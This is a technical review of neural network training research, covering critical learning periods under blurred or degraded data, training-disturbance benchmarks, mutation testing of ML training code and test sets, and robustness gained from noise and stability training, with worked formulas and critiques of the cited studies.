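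During ordinary training on clean data, the network's Fisher information rose sharply in the early epochs. It fell once accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy kept improving slowly. The harm done by a window of blur followed nearly the same curve.

The blur also changed how information was distributed across the layers. In the undamaged network, most of the information was in the middle layers. After 100 epochs of blur, more of it was in the last layers, and it stayed there when the sharp images returned. If the blur ended earlier, the network could partly reorganize. Upside-down images did not change the distribution, which is consistent with the finding that they caused no lasting loss.

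Achille and colleagues suggest that the network forms its important connections early and then loses the ability to redistribute them. But they did not change the Fisher information on its own to see whether sensitivity would change too, so they have shown only a correlation. Many things change early in training, and two curves that rise and fall at about the same time are easy to match, especially when the fit has three adjustable constants, as theirs did.

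Fisher information can also fall simply because a model becomes more confident in its predictions. Take a model with one weight and two categories, where the probability of the first category is p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p)x². For x = 1, this is 0.25 when the model is undecided (p = 0.5) but only about 0.01 when it is confident (p = 0.99). Growing confidence may therefore explain some of the fall during training. The total amount of Fisher information cannot fully explain why a network fails to recover, because the blurred network failed to recover even though its Fisher information remained unusually high after the blur ended.

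### The learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. In the main experiment, it shrank by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs of blur it was down to 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its starting value. The network then trained for 160 epochs on clean data, but with much smaller updates than the clean baseline had.

Achille and colleagues checked whether a critical period depends on a shrinking learning rate by repeating the experiment with a constant one. A critical period still appeared, over a longer time scale, so a shrinking rate is not necessary. However, the constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value, so larger updates might still have repaired the damage.

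Pawlak tested that directly by resetting the learning rate to its starting value of 0.1 when training switched to clean images, and the lasting loss almost disappeared. Smaller resets helped less, and lowering the rate made the loss worse. A critical period therefore does occur under the standard settings, but the harm can be largely reversed.

Resetting the learning rate may repair the damaged network by effectively training it again from the start. The network gets the same sequence of learning rates as a new one, and large updates can overwrite much of what it had learned. The result suggests that weights from blurred training are only slightly worse than random weights as a starting point, so it doesn't show that the early epochs were useful.

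Starting on too little clean data can also cause lasting harm. Pawlak trained networks on 1,000 clean photographs, 2% of the training set, before giving them all 50,000. This caused a larger lasting loss than the blur had, and resetting the learning rate removed it entirely. A tester who finds lasting harm after starting on deformed data should therefore compare it with the harm from starting on too little clean data.

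### Competition between two inputs

A temporary fault in one of two sensors can make a network ignore that sensor permanently. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, split each CIFAR-10 photograph into left and right halves and fed them into separate pathways that joined later in the network. They blurred only the right half at first, then trained the network for 180 epochs with both halves sharp.

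To see which half each unit of the network used, they held one half fixed, changed the other, and measured how much the unit's output varied. If L is the variation caused by changing the left half and R the variation caused by changing the right, the score is

(L − R) / (L + R)

A score of 1 means the unit responds only to the left half, −1 only to the right, and 0 equally to both. After normal training, most units scored near 0. After a long early blur, they responded almost only to the left half, although both halves had been sharp for 180 epochs. An accuracy test alone would have missed most of this change, because one half of a photograph is often enough to recognize the object, and accuracy therefore fell much less than might be expected.

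The loss was greater when the task required both inputs. In another experiment, a network had to recognize one of 400 human actions from two frames of a video. For a limited period, Kleinman and colleagues paired frames from unrelated videos. Each frame was undamaged, but together they no longer showed a movement. When they did this early in training, final accuracy fell by up to 20%.

A network that learned to fill in hidden parts of the frames before it learned to name the actions was much less affected. The researchers suggest that filling in one frame with the help of the other forces the network to use both. But this network also trained separately on the action labels for 20 epochs after the damage, which may have contributed.

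### A version simple enough to calculate

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, explain this competition with networks that only multiply and add, which makes their learning possible to calculate. Their network has two parallel pathways and sums the results. Write S for how strongly a feature of the input should affect the output, and a and b for the strengths that the two pathways have learned so far. If the layers within a pathway are equally strong, the equations reduce to

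Growth of a ∝ D × a^(2 − 2/D) × (S − a − b)

where D is the number of layers. The same rule applies to b, with b and a exchanged.

With one layer, the exponent is 0, so both pathways grow at the same rate whatever their strengths. With two layers, the exponent is 1, and a pathway that is ten times stronger grows ten times faster. With four layers, it is 1.5, and the stronger pathway grows about 32 times faster. Both stop growing when a + b reaches S. If a tester blocks one pathway early in training, the other becomes stronger and learns the whole feature before the blocked pathway can catch up. Blocking a pathway late has little effect because there is almost nothing left to learn.

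The simulations matched this prediction. With four layers and one pathway blocked during the first 150 epochs, the open pathway learned every feature. When a block of the same length started at epoch 750 instead, the two pathways shared the features equally. The learning rate was constant, so shrinking updates can't explain the difference.

However, a + b equals S in both cases, so the finished networks give the same answers and differ only in their division of labor. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) raises a related objection in its appendix, attributing these critical periods to artificial defects in one half of the network that the other half compensates for. That is different from a whole network losing its ability to learn.

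Kleinman and colleagues did find a loss of accuracy in a second task, filling in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table. The network saw 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. It trained first on a table built from ten underlying patterns, then on another built from five. Long training on the first table made the final predictions worse, and the effect was larger in deeper networks. A single-layer network was unaffected, but it could not predict the missing entries anyway.

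Two further results limit the comparison with blurred images. Starting with a simpler table, built from two patterns, did no harm, although blurred photographs are arguably simpler than sharp ones. The harm also disappeared when the network could see 3,000 or 4,000 entries, because that much clean data eventually determined the right answer. With fewer entries, starting on only part of the data did lasting harm, much as starting on 1,000 photographs did in Pawlak's experiment.

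### Whether early blur can help

Some researchers have argued the opposite, that a blurred start is useful. Newborn babies see poorly, and children who have cataracts removed late sometimes struggle to recognize whole faces. Vogelsang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that these children miss an early period of blurred vision, which teaches the brain to combine information over large areas. They supported this by training networks on blurred photographs of faces first and sharp ones later.

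In *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) repeated the experiment. They trained each network for 500 epochs, then tested it on recognizing faces at several levels of blur, including none. Networks trained on blurred images for 250 epochs and then on sharp ones did better overall than networks trained only on sharp images. But they did worse on sharp test images, so the whole advantage came from the blurred ones.

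Katzhendler and Weinshall objected that the comparison was unfair, because only one of these networks had seen both kinds of image. They added a network trained on a mix of blurred and sharp images throughout, and it beat the blur-first network at every level of blur. The benefit therefore came from seeing both kinds of image, and showing the blurred ones first was a disadvantage.

In another comparison, two networks had the same 500 epochs of mixed training, but one first trained on blurred images for 250 epochs. That network did worse despite the extra training. Features from networks that started on blurred images were also less useful for recognizing new faces and indoor scenes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early blur teaches a network to use the whole image.

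The idea appeared again in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, by Raj, Gandhi and colleagues (2025). On CIFAR-10, they blurred every image strongly for 13 epochs, then used a mixture of strong and weaker blur for the next 27. For the last 160, they blurred only a fifth of the images, so that the network would not lose its ability to handle blur. They tested the network on 15 deformations, which did not include the Gaussian blur used in training.

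| Training | Error on clean images | Average error on deformed images |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images only | 5.43% | 24.60% |
| Blur first, then a mixture | 6.63% | 17.58% |
| A fifth of the images blurred throughout | 6.18% | 18.02% |
| Sharp first, blur last | 14.95% | 35.98% |
| 20 blurred epochs, then only sharp images | 20.21% | 23.52% |

Raj and colleagues conclude that blurring images early in training improves robustness with only a small loss of accuracy on clean images. But blurring a fifth of the images throughout training gave nearly the same result, as expected if Katzhendler and Weinshall's objection is right. The difference was 0.44 points, which could easily be due to chance, since the blur-first method had an average error of 18.78% in another set of runs. The blur-first network was also trained on more blurred images, about 36% of the total compared with 20%.

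The last row is puzzling because the error on sharp images is nearly four times that of ordinary training, after only 20 epochs on blurred images and 180 on sharp ones. Raj and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, but forgetting how to handle blurred images should not raise the error on sharp ones. Achille and colleagues never saw such a large increase, even after much longer training on blurred images. Until someone repeats this run, it is weak evidence for either side.

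### Language models

Evidence from language models is less direct, because most of these experiments change the language or add noise instead of following damaged text with clean text. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) varied when models were first trained on a second language. People usually find a second language harder to learn after early childhood, but starting late did not make it harder for the models. The researchers could create such a critical period by adding a penalty on weight changes partway through training.

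A model can also keep traces of early data that it no longer uses. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models that learned one language and then switched to another, as children adopted from abroad do. Traces of the first language remained in the models' low-level features, which process basic properties of sound. The experimenters controlled the learning rate, so its decline can't explain the result. The location of the traces fits with the smooth filters that survived in the network Achille and colleagues first trained on blurred images.

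The first phase of training can also make a model more resistant to noisy data later in training. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) added a short phase of training on artificial data before pre-training on noisy text. This reduced the harm from several kinds of noise, and the benefit grew with the amount of noise.

Recovery is a different problem when the damage stops the model from learning at all. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), random noise in the pre-training text sometimes made the loss diverge, meaning it grew instead of falling. The risk depended on the kind and amount of noise and on the size of the model, which ranged from 480 million to 5.2 billion weights. The signals inside the diverging models differed from those caused by an excessive learning rate, so developers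 may be able to tell whether the data or the learning rate is at fault.

### StabilityBench

Blur experiments usually compare only the finished networks. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built StabilityBench to track how training responds to a short disturbance. They applied it to four reinforcement learning algorithms, which learned to control simulated robots, and to three sizes of GPT-2. The disturbances usually came 20 to 40% of the way through training.

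| What the disturbance changes | Reinforcement learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Noise in observations or actions | 5% of tokens masked |
| Optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes | Learning rate ten times higher for 10 steps, noise in the optimizer's memory of past gradients, or gradients rescaled by up to 20% | The same |
| Weights | Small random changes, or one layer reset | The same |
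| Learning signal | Noise in the rewards | 10% of gradient signs reversed, or softened training labels |

Only the first row counts as data in this scheme. But noisy rewards and softened labels also change what the model learns from, so someone testing with deformed data could reasonably include them. Disturbances to the optimizer and weights leave the data unchanged and test the training program instead.

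Zhang and colleagues measure recovery by how much of the lost performance returns:

Recovery rate = (final performance − lowest performance) / (performance before − lowest performance)

If a robot's score falls from 100 to 40 and ends at 85, it has regained 45 of the 60 points it lost, so the recovery rate is 75%. A run counts as an irreversible collapse if performance drops more than two standard deviations below its earlier level and stays there for 100 steps. Because runs last 50,000 steps or more, 100 steps is a short time, and some of these collapses might have been temporary.

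The clearest result came from a simulated running task, where the brief jump in learning rate permanently ruined training with an algorithm called PPO but left two others, SAC and TD3, unaffected. All three had been performing about equally well, so performance before a disturbance did not predict how well training would survive it. PPO also deteriorated under persistent action noise, while SAC and TD3 remained stable.

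Zhang and colleagues also report that models often recovered from early disturbances, while late ones frequently caused collapse. In the critical-period experiments, early damage was worse, but this difference may come from how the experiments were set up. The blur-first experiments always allowed 160 clean epochs afterward, whereas a disturbance 90% of the way through a fixed training run leaves little time to recover. The disturbances also differ, since a sudden jump in the learning rate can wreck a well-trained network, while a few blurred epochs do not.

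StabilityBench also includes a possible early warning. A separate model condenses measurements such as losses and gradients into a few numbers and learns how they behave in undisturbed training. Zhang and colleagues found that these numbers drifted away from their normal values before performance collapsed. The main table of results covers only three disturbances, none of which touches the data:

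| Disturbance | Steps to recover | Drift from normal |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in learning rate | No delay | 3.22 |
| Noise in the weights | No delay | 3.60 |
| Reversed gradient signs | 113 | 8.35 |

The disturbance with the largest drift also had the slowest recovery, but three conditions are too few to establish a general rule. Zhang and colleagues found the pattern by looking back over a fixed period before each known collapse, and they explicitly do not claim to predict failures. Some of the drift may also be a direct effect of the disturbance. To show that drift can serve as a warning, a tester would have to set an alarm threshold in advance, apply it during training, and count the false alarms.

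## Finding faults in training code and test sets

In the experiments so far, the training program was assumed to work as intended. A program with a bug can still produce an accurate model, because training adjusts the weights to reduce the error and can partly compensate for the bug. Developers can't check the finished weights directly, since nobody knows in advance what they should be, so they mostly rely on test accuracy, which can look normal despite the bug. Deformed training data can help to reveal such a bug, and can also show whether a test set is good enough to detect a fault.

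### A bug that accuracy does not reveal

Nakajima (2019), in *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software*, demonstrated the problem with two programs that trained a small network, with one hidden layer, to recognize MNIST digits. One program was probably correct, and the other was a copy with a deliberately inserted bug. The error fell and leveled off in nearly the same way in both programs, and accuracy on training and test digits was so similar that the curves gave no clear sign of the bug.

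Nakajima then used each trained network to deform its own training data. He adapted an attack that looks for small image changes that make a network give a wrong answer, but he kept the correct answer as the target. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network f on the original images.
2. For each training image x₀ with label t, find the new image x that minimizes ℓ(f(x), t) + λ × d(x, x₀). Here ℓ is the network's error on the new image, and d is the distance between the new image and the original. The smaller the constant λ, the further the image can drift.
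3. Train a new network with the same program on the new images, keeping the old labels.
4. Test the new network on ordinary test digits and compare its accuracy with the first network's.

Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with the correct program and about 40 with the faulty one. Both new networks scored close to 100% on their deformed training images, so they had learned the task, but much less of what the faulty program's network had learned carried over to ordinary digits.

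Nakajima hypothesizes that a bug distorts the trained model even when accuracy looks normal, and that retraining on images fitted to that model exposes the distortion. On the ordinary test digits, about 20% of the hidden neurons were inactive in the network trained by the correct program, compared with about 60% in the network trained by the faulty one.

However, each program had its own set of new images, and the faulty program's images looked more distorted. That program's larger loss may therefore come from the stronger deformation, the way it learns, or both. Training the correct program on the faulty program's images would help separate these causes.

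The experiment covers one dataset, one small network and one bug, so it can't show how often the method would miss a bug or raise a false alarm. Nakajima also chose his threshold, a loss of about 0.2, after seeing both results. A developer normally has no correct version of the program to compare with. To judge a loss of 0.25, the developer would need to know the losses that correct programs produce on the same task with the same λ.

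### Grading a test set with planted faults

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect deliberately planted faults. In ordinary software, the tester makes many copies of a working program and puts one small fault in each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A test that passes on the original but fails on a copy has detected, or "killed", that copy. The mutation score is the share of copies the tests kill. A low score suggests that the tests would miss real bugs too.

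Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, adapted this to neural networks. They plant a fault in the training data or the training program and then train a new model, the mutant. Five kinds of fault change the data:

| Change to the training data | Everyday cause |
|---|---|
| Duplicate some examples | Several sources supply the same data |
| Give some examples wrong labels | Annotators make mistakes |
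| Remove some examples | Someone deletes data by accident |
| Shuffle the examples | Developers overlook the order of the data |
| Add noise to some inputs | Rain, snow or dust affects a camera |

Each change can apply to the whole training set or to one type of data. Three other faults change the program by removing a layer, adding a layer, or removing a layer's activation functions, which allow a network to learn more than straight-line relationships.

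Ma and colleagues tested two networks for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They changed 1% of the training data at a time and trained 20 mutants for each kind of data fault. They tested the mutants only on images that the original model labeled correctly, and discarded any mutant that mislabeled more than 20% of these, because it differed too much from the original.

The ordinary mutation score would be of little use here, since a large test set nearly always contains at least one image that a given mutant gets wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore count categories:

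Mutation score = Σ K(m) / (number of mutants × number of categories)

K(m) is the number of categories in which mutant m mislabels at least one of the test images, and the sum runs over all mutants. Suppose there are ten categories and three mutants, which mislabel test images in four, seven and one of the categories respectively. The score is (4 + 7 + 1)/(3 × 10), or 40%. The ordinary score would be 100%, because every mutant mislabels at least one test image.

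To check the measure, Ma and colleagues compared test sets drawn evenly from all ten categories with sets of the same size drawn mostly from one. The even sets always scored higher, but the formula almost guarantees this result. In an uneven set of 1,000 images, about 800 come from one category and only about 22 from each of the others, so the set has fewer chances to catch an error in those nine categories. The experiment does not show that a test set with a higher score finds more real bugs.

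The score can also help identify weak parts of a test set. Ma and colleagues calculated it separately for each digit, using trained networks whose weights they had altered directly. For one MNIST network, the test images of the digit 3 had the lowest score, 6.25% out of a possible 10%, which suggests that the test set needs more difficult 3s.

### When a difference counts as detection

If a mutant mislabels an image that the original model gets right, the planted fault may not be the reason. Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds also disagree on some images. Shuffling the training examples has little more effect than changing the seed, so ordinary variation probably explains many of the errors it causes.

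This variation can produce a high score even when the training data and code have no faults. Suppose a network retrained on unchanged data mislabels 0.5% of the images that the original got right, and these errors are independent. With 100 test images per category, it would make at least one error in about 39% of the categories (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). With 500 images per category, the figure would be about 92%. The score therefore depends heavily on the size of the test set.

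Ma and colleagues fixed all the random seeds and trained on a single CPU thread, which makes each run repeatable. But this does not separate the effect of a fault from chance, because training takes a different path once the data change, as it did in Jordan's experiments after a change to a single bit. The CIFAR-10 mutants mislabeled 17.2% of the evenly drawn test images on average, but the original network was only 78.3% accurate, and two networks with that accuracy would probably disagree on many images even without a fault.

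*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) deals with this by comparing groups of models. According to the summary in *DeepMetis* (2021), DeepCrime by default trains the original program 20 times and each version with a planted fault 20 times. It counts the test set as detecting a fault only if the two sets of accuracies differ by more than chance would explain.

If accuracy varies as little between runs as it did in Jordan's experiments, comparing 20 runs of each kind can reveal a loss of around 0.1 points, which a single pair of runs would not reveal. But comparing accuracies can miss a fault that changes which images the model gets wrong without changing the total number of errors.

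Humbatova and colleagues also based their faults on mistakes that developers had actually made. They proposed 35 kinds of fault and implemented 24. Five of these change the training data:

- giving some examples wrong labels
- removing some examples
- removing examples from categories that are already small
- adding noise to some inputs
- copying the examples of one common category and labeling the copies as another category

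The others change the program or its settings, for example by lowering the learning rate, shortening training or replacing the function that measures the error.

A planted fault is most useful if it can be detected but is not so severe that any test set would reveal it. For faults with an adjustable strength, DeepCrime therefore searches for a suitable setting by repeatedly halving the range. If removing half of the training examples is easy to detect, it tries a quarter, and if that is not detected, it tries a fraction between the two. Each kind of fault gets its own mutation score. DeepCrime's scores were more sensitive to changes in test set quality than those of DeepMutation++, a later version of DeepMutation that alters the weights of trained models.

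### Whether changing data is mutation testing at all

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, object that this research blurs the difference between a program and its tests. They compare training to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and then revise the program until it passes. In this comparison, the training examples are the tests, and the training algorithm takes the programmer's role by revising the model. Mislabeling an example therefore changes a test, whereas mutation testing normally changes the program.

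This objection holds only in part, because the mutation score measures the quality of a separate, unchanged test set, and training on mislabeled examples does produce a different model to run that test set on. Panichella and Liem recognize two sets of tests, one for training and one for evaluation, and mainly ask researchers to state which program they are changing and which tests they are assessing.

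Their doubts about realism are harder to answer. Classical mutation testing depends on two assumptions:

- Competent programmers write code that is nearly correct, so small changes resemble their mistakes.
- Tests that detect small faults also detect most complex ones.

Panichella and Liem point out that a serious data problem need not be small. A training set that underrepresents some group can lead to discriminatory decisions even though no single example in it is wrong. It is also unclear what "nearly correct" means for a model, since a perfect score on the test set doesn't guarantee that the model behaves as people intended. Faults planted in a finished model fit the classical scheme better, but some are unrealistic, because no training program would suddenly duplicate a layer.

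### Comparing planted faults with real ones

Researchers can measure whether planted faults resemble real ones. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) collected 86 real faults, 19 in training data and 67 in training programs, along with corrected versions. They used DeepCrime to plant artificial faults in each corrected version and DeepMutation++ to alter its trained models. They trained the faulty, corrected and DeepCrime versions five times each.

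For every test input t, they calculated the share of runs in which the corrected model was right and the other model wrong. Write M(t) for this share when the other model has a planted fault and F(t) when it has the real fault. Two measures compare them:

Coupling = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ M(t)

Overlap = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ max(M(t), F(t))

Coupling is high if the inputs that detect the planted fault also detect the real one. Overlap is high only if the reverse is also true. Suppose there are three test inputs, with M = 0.8, 0.2, 0 and F = 0.6, 0.2, 0.8. The smaller values for each input add up to 0.8 and the M values add up to 1.0, so the coupling is 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. The larger values add up to 1.8, so the overlap is only 0.8/1.8 = 0.44. The overlap is lower because the real fault also causes errors on the third input, where the planted fault causes none.

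DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 real faults and the highest median overlap for 64, with ties counted in DeepCrime's favor. Planting faults before training therefore produces more realistic mutants than altering a finished model. The resemblance to real faults was still modest, because most of DeepCrime's kinds of fault had a median coupling above 0.5 but their median overlaps were only about 0.15 to 0.25.

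Planted faults matched real data faults even less closely. No overlap exceeded 0.4, whereas some planted faults matched real program faults almost perfectly. The real data faults included missing values, outliers, duplicates and inconsistent entries, which DeepCrime's five data changes only partly imitate.

Ahmed and colleagues also found cases where a fault could not be detected from accuracy. In one, with only 20 training examples, every DeepCrime mutant was 100% accurate, while the model with the real fault scored about 60%. They recommend checking beforehand that a model's results can change measurably, and looking at its error score and confidence as well as its accuracy.

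### The cost of retraining

DeepCrime's realistic mutants take a lot of computing time and storage. In the 2025 study, it produced a median of 153 mutants per real fault. With five runs each, that is 765 trainings, and with the default of 20 it would be 3,060. For some of the programs, this took days. The first of two parts of *DeepCrime mutations for MNIST* (2021), which contains saved models for one digit classifier, is 38.9 gigabytes.

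Altering finished models is much faster. In an earlier comparison on MNIST, DeepMutation++ took less than 49 minutes and DeepCrime more than 123 hours. *MuFF* (2025) presents a newer tool of this type. It generated mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime but was slightly less sensitive to the quality of the test set. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) instead plants fewer kinds of fault to save time.

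In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) tried to predict the result of retraining. They used 71 small classifiers and 11 of DeepCrime's faults to create 25,252 pairs of models, each an original and a mutant trained from the same seed. Subtracting the original's weights from the mutant's gives the change the fault caused. They trained another network to predict this change from the original model and a description of the fault. Adding the predicted change to a new model's weights gives an artificial mutant without retraining.

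The researchers compared the artificial mutants with 12 real faults, using the overlap measure from their earlier study:

| Source of the mutants | Median overlap with real faults |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random weight changes as large as TensorMutation's | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

Only TensorMutation's lead over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. The overlap figures in general are also harder to interpret because random changes, which imitate no particular fault, scored almost as high as DeepCrime. Some test inputs are probably so close to the border between two categories that almost any disturbance causes an error, which would create some overlap even between unrelated faults.

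The overlap also depends on how severe the faults are. If a real fault causes ten times as many errors as a planted one, the overlap cannot exceed 0.1, even if the real fault causes every error that the planted one does. DeepCrime avoids very severe faults because mild ones are better for distinguishing good test sets from weak ones, so its mutants can still be useful for grading test sets when the overlap is low.

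TensorMutation saves time only for people who can reuse the prediction network, since its developers first had to train more than 25,000 mutants. So far it works only for simple classifiers and for faults in the training program. Ahmed and colleagues left out data faults because few real examples exist for comparison. They cite a survey that found 16 studies with collections of real faults, and all but one, CleanML, concern programs.

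All 19 data faults in the 2025 study came from CleanML, a collection of faulty tables with several ways of cleaning them but no definitive corrected version. Ahmed and colleagues therefore tried every suitable cleaning method and treated the version that gave the best results as correct. They also had to add a neural network of their own, because CleanML used older kinds of classifier.

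## What the tests say about noise, attacks and natural change

Testers usually hope to generalize beyond the deformations they chose, which the evidence supports only under certain conditions. For example, they may expect a network trained on noise to cope with fog, a network that tolerates random noise to be safe from attackers, or results on artificial blur to predict results from a badly focused camera.

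### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

There is a mathematical reason to expect noise in training to have general benefits. Bishop showed in a 1995 paper, *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, that a small amount of input noise acts as a penalty on the network's sensitivity. Take a network with one output f(x), a correct answer y, and the squared error (f(x) − y)². Add noise ε to the input, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in every pixel independently. For small noise, the output changes roughly in proportion to the slope of f:

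f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x)

Inserting this into the squared error and averaging over the noise gives

Average error ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖²

The cross term disappears because the noise is positive as often as it is negative. A more exact calculation adds a term for the curvature of f, but that term averages to about zero once the network's output is close to the average correct answer for similar inputs.

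The second term is the penalty. With σ = 0.1, it adds 0.09 to the ordinary error of a network whose slope has length 3, but only 0.01 if the length is 1. Training with noise therefore favors networks whose output changes slowly around the training examples. The penalty covers the slope in every direction, not just the directions of the noise samples, so it should also help with other small changes.

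The argument is weaker for fog or a strong loss of contrast, which change an image so much that the slope at the original is a poor guide to the network's output on the changed image. Low sensitivity can also reduce accuracy. In the experiments by Petrini and colleagues, the most accurate networks were also the most sensitive to noise.

### Stability training and plain augmentation

The usual way to train on deformations is data augmentation, which adds deformed copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) proposed an alternative in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, after noticing that nearly identical images could produce very different outputs. For example, a network gave "fox" a score of 27% for one video frame and 63% for the next.

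Stability training gives the network an original image x and a noisy copy x′, and minimizes

L = L₀(x) + α × D(f(x), f(x′))

L₀ is the ordinary error on the original image, D measures the difference between the two outputs, and α sets how much that difference counts. For a classifier, a common choice for D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σⱼ P(j|x) ln[P(j|x) / P(j|x′)]

Here P(j|x) is the probability that the network gives to category j for image x. If it gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% for the original, but 60% and 40% for the noisy copy, then D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If the two sets of probabilities match, D is 0, even if the network is wrong about both images. D doesn't use the label, so the network learns the right answer only from its error on the original image.

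Zheng and colleagues left the label out of the noisy half because plain augmentation had hurt their network. On a task of ranking images by similarity, the network scored 7,312 without augmentation. Augmentation with noise lowered the score to 6,300 at σ = 0.1 and to 5,065 at σ = 0.2, while stability training raised it slightly, to 7,368.

They also applied the method to an ImageNet classifier and tested it on JPEG-compressed photographs. The stability training had not included JPEG compression. The table shows how often the network's first choice was correct.

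| Test photographs | Ordinary network | After stability training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61.1% | 67.9% |

Training with Gaussian noise also helped with compression, a different deformation, and helped most when the compression was strong. But the classification experiment didn't include a network trained with plain noise augmentation, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the extra loss term.

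*Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) compared stability training with data augmentation on 200 ImageNet categories. The researchers first trained a network on clean images for up to 30 epochs, then continued for 10 more with either method. With Gaussian noise in both training and testing, the best augmented network beat the best stability-trained one near the noise level at which the researchers had selected it, but did worse at other levels. Augmentation with badly chosen settings did serious damage. The stability-trained networks varied much less, even though the researchers tried 12 settings for them and only 8 for augmentation.

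The difference also appeared when the test used a deformation absent from training. Laermann and colleagues trained networks on images that they had shrunk and enlarged again, then tested them on JPEG images. Even the best network trained with data augmentation did nearly 10% worse than the network trained without deformed images, while stability training did not reduce performance. Stability training worked best with Gaussian noise for every noise-type test deformation, a category in which they included compression and resizing. However, training on noise-type deformations did not noticeably improve results on rotated or shifted images.

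The comparison is slightly uneven because stability training processes two copies of each image. Doubling the number of epochs for augmentation improved its worst results but barely changed its best ones, so the extra computation probably doesn't explain the difference.

### From one kind of noise to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that networks trained on one kind of noise can fail on another. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, which made the success rate for guessing 6.25%, and trained a separate network on each deformation. Each network beat human observers on the deformation it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, although the two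 kinds of noise look similar to people.

Training on more deformations did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on every deformation in the set except one of these two noises. Both did well on the deformations they were trained on, but scored only about 11 to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) found much better transfer in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* They trained networks to distinguish birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, and measured robustness as accuracy on deformed images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Under Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and speckle noise (which is stronger in bright areas), an ordinary network scored between 0.79 and 0.87. A network trained on any one of the three scored at least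 0.96 on all of them. Four kinds of blur showed the same pattern.

Severity probably explains much of the difference. Laugros and colleagues stopped increasing a deformation once people found it visually disturbing, and their ordinary network kept about four fifths of its accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues used eight levels of salt-and-pepper noise, four of which replaced at least half the pixels. They also removed the color and reduced the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. Bishop's argument applies only to small changes, so we would expect better transfer for the milder noise.

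Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, likewise point to the very strong noise in the earlier experiment. They continued training a network already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images. With a well-chosen noise level, this beat almost all earlier defenses on ImageNet-C. They also report gains on deformations other than noise. However, they had based the candidate noise levels on those in ImageNet-C, so the training was close to part of the test.

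Researchers disagree about whether the training noise should vary in strength. Rusak and colleagues got their best results with one fixed level. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) instead draws the level at random, arguing that a network can memorize a fixed level and then do poorly at others.

Training on some deformations seems to help little against very different ones, even when the damage is mild. Laugros and colleagues trained one network on nine deformations, including blur, rotation and changed colors, but not Gaussian noise. Its score under Gaussian noise was 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary network and 0.96 for one that had also trained on the noise. Training on the nine alone therefore gave only about an eighth of the improvement that training on all ten did.

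### Similarity explains much of the gain

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They noticed that training on shifted and rotated images helped a network handle motion blur, although blur was not one of the deformations used in training. The training program sometimes laid several shifted copies of a photograph on top of one another, which looks like blur. Training images can therefore resemble the test images even when the test's own deformations are left out of the training data, as the ImageNet-C rules recommend.

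To measure such similarities, they describe each deformation t by its average effect on the features in a network's last hidden layer. Write g(t) for this effect. The distance from a training scheme to a test deformation c is then

Distance = minₐ ‖g(a) − average g(c)‖

where a runs over 100,000 randomly generated training deformations. The formula uses the closest one rather than the average because a network can learn from rare examples. In a test with a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

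Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine ordinary image edits. Combinations that came closer to a standard deformation usually gave a lower test error on it. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 deformations, and brightness was among the exceptions.

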